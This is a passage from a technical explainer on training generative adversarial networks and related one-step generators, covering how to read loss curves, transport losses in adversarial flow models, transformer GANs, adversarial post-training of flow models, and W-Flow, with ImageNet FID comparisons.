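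The bias disappears as the learned discriminator approaches the optimal one. Shannon and colleagues' divergence result depends on the same condition, which requires many discriminator updates but not so many that the discriminator overfits. Errors caused by the real training set persist throughout training because the discriminator is repeatedly trained on the same real examples.

### Reading the loss curves

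A discriminator that assigns every sample a probability of 1/2 has a mean cross-entropy of log 2 (or twice that, if the code adds the losses on real and generated samples instead of averaging them). To interpret the training loss, we also need the loss on held-out real images and new generated ones.

| Loss on training data | Loss on held-out data | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near log 2 | Near log 2 | The distributions match, or the discriminator is too weak |
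| Near 0 | Near 0 | The distributions differ, perhaps only in a trivial artefact |
| Near 0 | Much higher | The discriminator has memorized training images |

When both losses are near log 2, training a stronger discriminator from scratch can reveal a difference that the current one misses.

A discriminator's loss can be near 0 even when the samples look good, as the checkerboard patterns in DCGAN images showed. *Self-Supervised Temporal Super-Resolution of Energy Data using Generative Adversarial Transformer* (2025) describes a simpler shortcut. If real and generated sequences have different lengths, a discriminator can separate them by length alone and ignore the patterns inside them.

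To measure memorization, Karras and colleagues compare the mean logits for training, validation and generated images:

r_v = (training − validation)/(training − generated)

An r_v of 0 means no overfitting, and 1 means the discriminator treats unseen real images like generated ones. If the three means are 2, −1 and −2, then r_v = ¾.

The generator's loss is harder to interpret because it also depends on how well trained the discriminator is. In the A/B example, the generator q = (0.4, 0.6) has a non-saturating loss of 0.693 against an untrained discriminator that always answers ½. Once the discriminator reaches its optimum, the loss rises to 0.994, although the generator hasn't changed. If the generator then moves much closer to the data, to (0.7, 0.3), and the discriminator reaches its new optimum, the loss is 0.715, which is still higher than at the start.

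Brock and colleagues showed how strongly the loss curves depend on the balance between the networks by freezing one of them shortly before BigGAN would have collapsed. When they froze the generator, the discriminator's loss slowly fell toward zero, although the images stayed the same. When they froze the discriminator, its loss rose from its normal range of 0 to 3 to more than 300. The generator was far ahead by this measure, even though it had collapsed.

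## Classifier losses combined with other training objectives

### Many generators with the same loss

A GAN's objective depends on the generator only through q, the distribution of its samples, so it doesn't matter which noise value produces which sample. Suppose the noise and the data are both N(0, 1). The generators G(z) = z and G(z) = −z both match the data exactly, as does a generator that flips the sign of z only when |z| is below 1, so every discriminator gives all three the same value of V. In several dimensions, any rotation of standard Gaussian noise also matches standard Gaussian data.

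The samples are equally good whichever mapping the generator learns, but this freedom may make training harder. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Flow Models* that the generator keeps drifting among the possible mappings, which they consider a key reason GANs are hard to train. In their experiment on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, ordinary GANs learned different mappings from different random initializations.

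A second training objective can select one mapping, most directly by specifying the output for each noise value. *GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) does this to speed up a diffusion model by training a sampler that takes only a few steps. One loss compares the fast sampler's image with the image that the slow sampler makes from the same noise. An adversarial loss reduces artifacts and improves fine detail.

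### The loss of adversarial flow models

A generator trained from scratch has no slow sampler to copy. Lin and colleagues instead penalize the distance between each noise vector and its output:

transport loss = E[‖G(z) − z‖²]/n

Here n is the number of dimensions, which must be the same for the noise and the data. In the example above, this loss is 0 for G(z) = z and 4 for G(z) = −z. By Brenier's theorem, when the noise has a density, exactly one of the mappings that reproduce the data has the lowest average squared distance. In one dimension, this mapping is the increasing one.

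The full losses for a one-step generator are

discriminator loss = −E[log σ(s(x) − s(G(z)))] + λ_gp E[‖∇s(x)‖² + ‖∇s(G(z))‖²] + λ_cp E[(s(x) + s(G(z)))²]

generator loss = −E[log σ(s(G(z)) − s(x))] + λ_ot E[‖G(z) − z‖²]/n

The leading term of each is the relativistic pairing loss, and the λ_gp term contains the R1 and R2 gradient penalties, as in R3GAN.

Exact gradient penalties are expensive because each discriminator update has to differentiate a gradient. Lin and colleagues avoid this by adding a small Gaussian perturbation εu to the sample, with ε = 0.01, and measuring how much the logit changes:

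‖∇s(x)‖² ≈ E[(s(x) − s(x + εu))²]/ε²

The logit is nearly linear over such a short distance, so it changes by about εu·∇s(x), whose mean square is ε²‖∇s(x)‖². If the slope is 3 in one dimension, a perturbation of 0.012 changes the logit by 0.036 and gives an estimate of 12.96 for the squared slope, but the average over many perturbations is 9. Computing the penalties on only a quarter of each batch did not reduce quality.

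The pairing loss doesn't change when both logits shift by the same amount, so the λ_cp term keeps them centred on zero. Logits of 7 and 6 give the same pairing loss as 0.5 and −0.5, but the λ_cp term is 169λ_cp for the first pair and zero for the second. Ordinary binary cross-entropy prevents this shift because it scores each logit separately.

The transport loss can also pull the generator away from the data. Suppose the data are N(0, 4), with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator is G(z) = az. The correct mapping has a = 2, but the transport loss, (a − 1)², is lowest at a = 1. With the log-ratio loss and an optimal discriminator, training settles at a = 1.59 if λ_ot = 0.2 and at a = 1.96 if λ_ot = 0.01. A generator that starts with a negative a settles at −0.97 when λ_ot = 0.2, so the transport loss doesn't always correct a wrong mapping. Lin and colleagues found that, in one dimension,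 a small λ_ot left the generator in local minima and a large one made it copy the noise. They therefore start with a fairly large λ_ot and reduce it during training.

The two generator losses are hard to balance because the size of the discriminator's gradient depends on the discriminator's architecture and changes during training. Lin and colleagues divide this gradient by a running average of its size, which lets them use similar values of λ_ot for small and large models.

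They also warn against showing the discriminator the noise vector. In training, they draw real images and noise independently, so any real image can appear with any noise vector, but the generator produces only one image per noise vector. For example, if G(z) = z, the generated pairs lie on a line, while the real pairs fill the plane. A discriminator that saw the pairs could always tell them apart, even if the generated images had the same distribution as the real ones.

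### Ablations and ImageNet results

Lin and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, which a pretrained autoencoder compresses to 4,096 numbers each. Both networks are slightly modified diffusion transformers, a standard architecture for diffusion models. The table shows the FID of their smallest model after 20 epochs (passes through the data), averaged over two runs.

| Gradient penalty λ_gp | λ_ot = 0 | λ_ot = 0.1 | λ_ot = 0.2 | λ_ot = 0.5 |
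|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 178 | 60 | 70 | 178 |
| 0.25 | 175 | 55 | 54 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 74 | 58 | 62 |

Training diverged without the transport loss, however strong the gradient penalty was. After 100 epochs, the FID was 29.4 with λ_ot kept at 0.2 and 8.51 with λ_ot gradually reduced to 0.01.

The transport loss clearly stabilizes this architecture, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so by determining how noise maps to data. It could also work by damping oscillation. In the Dirac-GAN with the noise fixed at 0, the transport loss is θ², and for λ_ot below ½ it gives both eigenvalues a real part of −λ_ot. Training then converges, even though there is only one way to map a single noise value to a single data point.

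The largest one-step model, with 673 million parameters, reached an FID of 3.98. Discriminator augmentation and classifier guidance lowered this to 2.38, mostly because of guidance. Guidance adds a generator loss that rewards images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the requested class. If the classes are well separated, the classifier's output can be flat around the generated samples, as a discriminator's can. Lin and colleagues therefore add noise to the samples before classifying them, but on ImageNet this improved the best FID only from 2.40 to 2.36.

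Lin and colleagues also made the generator deeper by passing its internal state through the same 28 layers two or four times, without producing an image between passes. Two passes gave an FID of 2.08 and four gave 1.94. Models with about the same number of parameters that generated an image in two or four steps scored 2.11 and 2.02. They conclude that depth, rather than the training method, may limit the quality of one-step generators.

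The method has other GAN problems. It doesn't solve vanishing gradients, and when training stalled, Lin and colleagues restored an earlier version of the discriminator. A running average of the generator's weights performed far better than the current weights, which suggests that the networks still oscillated. Giving the two networks different learning rates did not help. Each generator update took about 3.6 times as much computation as in MeanFlow, a one-step method without a discriminator, but the adversarial model needed fewer epochs, so its training took about 1.9 times as much computation in total.

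### Feature alignment in a transformer GAN

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained GANs with transformers for both networks and no transport loss. They also used the pairing loss and approximate R1 and R2 penalties. A transformer GAN can therefore train with an unconstrained mapping, although this one's architecture departs further from the standard design. A transport loss isn't defined for most GANs, because their noise vectors are much smaller than their outputs.

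A discriminator can tell real images from generated ones using trivial features, such as the checkerboard pattern in DCGAN images. Hyun and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the discriminator's last layer to match the features that DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, extracts from the same image. They apply this loss only to real images and never directly to the generator. The loss still improved the generator's FID substantially throughout training, presumably because better features gave the generator more useful gradients. Enlarging the discriminator also helped more than enlarging the generator.

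Early layers of the generator initially contributed little to the image. To make them useful, Hyun and colleagues have several intermediate layers also produce images, add noise to these images, and pass them to the discriminator. Images from the earliest layers get the most noise, so only their coarse structure matters. Larger models also needed lower learning rates. A medium-sized model diverged at the small model's rate, and reducing the rate in inverse proportion to the network's width prevented the divergence.

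The largest model, GAT-XL, reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet after 60 epochs, against 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL. Since pretrained features can make the FID misleadingly low, Hyun and colleagues also computed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. GAT-XL led by more on this measure, scoring 1.86 against 2.62, and its recall was also higher, at 0.572 against 0.530.

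### Post-training a flow model

Flow matching determines the mapping from noise to images without a discriminator. Training mixes a real image x with noise z to get (1 − t)x + tz, for t between 0 and 1. A network learns to predict the velocity z − x from the mixture, using squared error. Many pairs of images and noise can produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average of their velocities. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities backward in many small steps.

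*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* uses a discriminator to change which errors the network makes. A network of limited size can't predict every average exactly, and squared error penalizes all errors of the same size equally, whether or not they are visible. The paper's hypothesis is that a discriminator learns a better measure of error.

Restricting the discriminator's score to a linear function of the velocity, as described earlier, also keeps the average velocity as the target. Suppose the true velocity at some point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the generator should predict 0. An unrestricted discriminator could recognize every 0 as generated, but a linear score can't separate 0 from an equal mixture of +1 and −1. The optimal score is therefore zero everywhere, and predicting 0 remains an equilibrium.

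The discriminator's least-squares loss pulls its score toward 1 for true velocities and −1 for predicted ones. The generator is trained to raise the score of its predictions to 1. Both networks start from a pretrained flow-matching model, and the discriminator gets 16 updates for each generator update. The table shows FID on ImageNet for SiT, which works on compressed images, and JiT, which works on pixels. "Guided" is the best FID when guidance pushes samples toward the requested class.

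| Model | SiT, unguided | SiT, guided | JiT, unguided | JiT, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.26 | 2.06 | 7.17 | 1.86 |
| 10 more epochs of flow matching | 8.64 | 2.02 | 9.30 | 1.94 |
| 10 epochs of adversarial training | 3.63 | 1.53 | 3.57 | 1.80 |

Further flow matching did not produce the same improvement, so the extra training alone can't explain it. Unguided SiT's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.69, so its improvement did not come from reduced variety. JiT's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.65. A text-to-image model also improved. Its guided score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

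The method still needs careful tuning. SiT diverged, and its FID rose to 295, when the discriminator was updated eight times per generator update instead of 16. Adding a transport loss, which had been essential for Lin and colleagues, worsened SiT's unguided FID from 3.63 to 4.50. Training from scratch also worked, but more slowly than flow matching. SiT also still needs 250 steps per image, unlike the one-step models.

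### Which classification loss these methods use

None of these main models uses the original binary cross-entropy loss on individual samples. Lin et al., Hyun et al. and Oganov et al. use the pairing loss, which is also a cross-entropy but is computed on predictions of which sample in a pair is real.

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* includes a direct comparison of the non-saturating cross-entropy loss with two alternatives, using SiT:

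| Classification loss | FID, unguided | FID, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, non-saturating | 3.54 | 1.58 |
| Hinge | 4.00 | 1.57 |
| Least squares | 3.63 | 1.53 |

Least squares is the paper's preferred loss and also had better Inception scores, but cross-entropy had the lowest unguided FID. All three losses greatly improved on the original FID of 8.26, so the choice among them mattered much less here than adding a discriminator.

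### One-step generators without a discriminator

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, train a one-step generator called W-Flow without a discriminator. Like the earlier MMD generators, it attracts generated samples to real ones and pushes them away from each other. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate two batches of samples and draw a batch of real images.
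2. Match the first generated batch to the real batch at the lowest total squared distance, with some smoothing, so that every real image receives its share. For each generated sample, average the real images matched to it.
3. Match the first generated batch to the second in the same way, and average again.
4. Move each sample in the first batch by the difference between its two averages, and train the generator to output the moved sample.

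Suppose half of the data lie at 0 and half at 6, and the generated samples lie at −0.1 and 0.1 in both batches. With little smoothing, the matching sends −0.1 to 0 and 0.1 to 6, and it matches each generated sample to the one at the same position in the other generated batch. The samples then move by 0.1 and 5.9. The matching thus moves generated samples directly toward a missing mode, whereas the optimal GAN discriminator in the cats-and-dogs example gave the generator no direction.

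These moves follow the steepest descent of the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed and corrected transport distance. In theory, they stop only when q = p. Han and colleagues prove that the moving samples approximate this descent as the batches grow and the steps shrink, but the proof they cite that the descent reaches the data distribution covers only Gaussians. In a test on face data with 95% older adults and 5% children, W-Flow produced both groups. The Drifting Model, another one-step method without a discriminator, produced almost no children. Han and colleagues did not run this test on a GAN.

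On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29, the best one-step result when it appeared in May 2026. The table compares it with the other one-step generators. All except StyleGAN-XL work on compressed images.

| Generator | Discriminator | Pretrained features or classifier | Parameters | Epochs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow-XL | No | None | 676M | 240 | 3.43 |
| Adversarial flow, 28 layers | Yes | Classifier for guidance | 673M | 125 | 2.38 |
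| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | Features and guidance | 166M | not given | 2.30 |
| GAT-XL | Yes | DINOv2 features | 602M | 60 | 2.18 |
| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | Yes | Classifier for guidance | 675M | 120 | 1.94 |
| W-Flow-B | No | Autoencoder features | 133M | 1,280 | 1.52 |
| W-Flow-L | No | Autoencoder features | 463M | 1,280 | 1.35 |

The results show that a one-step generator can reach a very low FID without an adversary, but not that removing the discriminator caused the improvement. W-Flow also trained about ten times as long as the adversarial flow models, and it matches samples in the feature space of a pretrained masked autoencoder, a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Training time isn't the whole explanation, since W-Flow-L had already reached an FID of 1.55 after 384 epochs, but Han and colleagues did not train a GAN with the same features for comparison.

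The W-Flow paper compared different divergences using the same features and a short training run. The Sinkhorn divergence gave an FID of 7.29, against 10.17 for the KL divergence and 10.40 for the MMD. Both the transport matching and the pretrained features therefore contributed to the result. Text-to-image generation, where adversarial post-training has already helped, remains future work for W-Flow.
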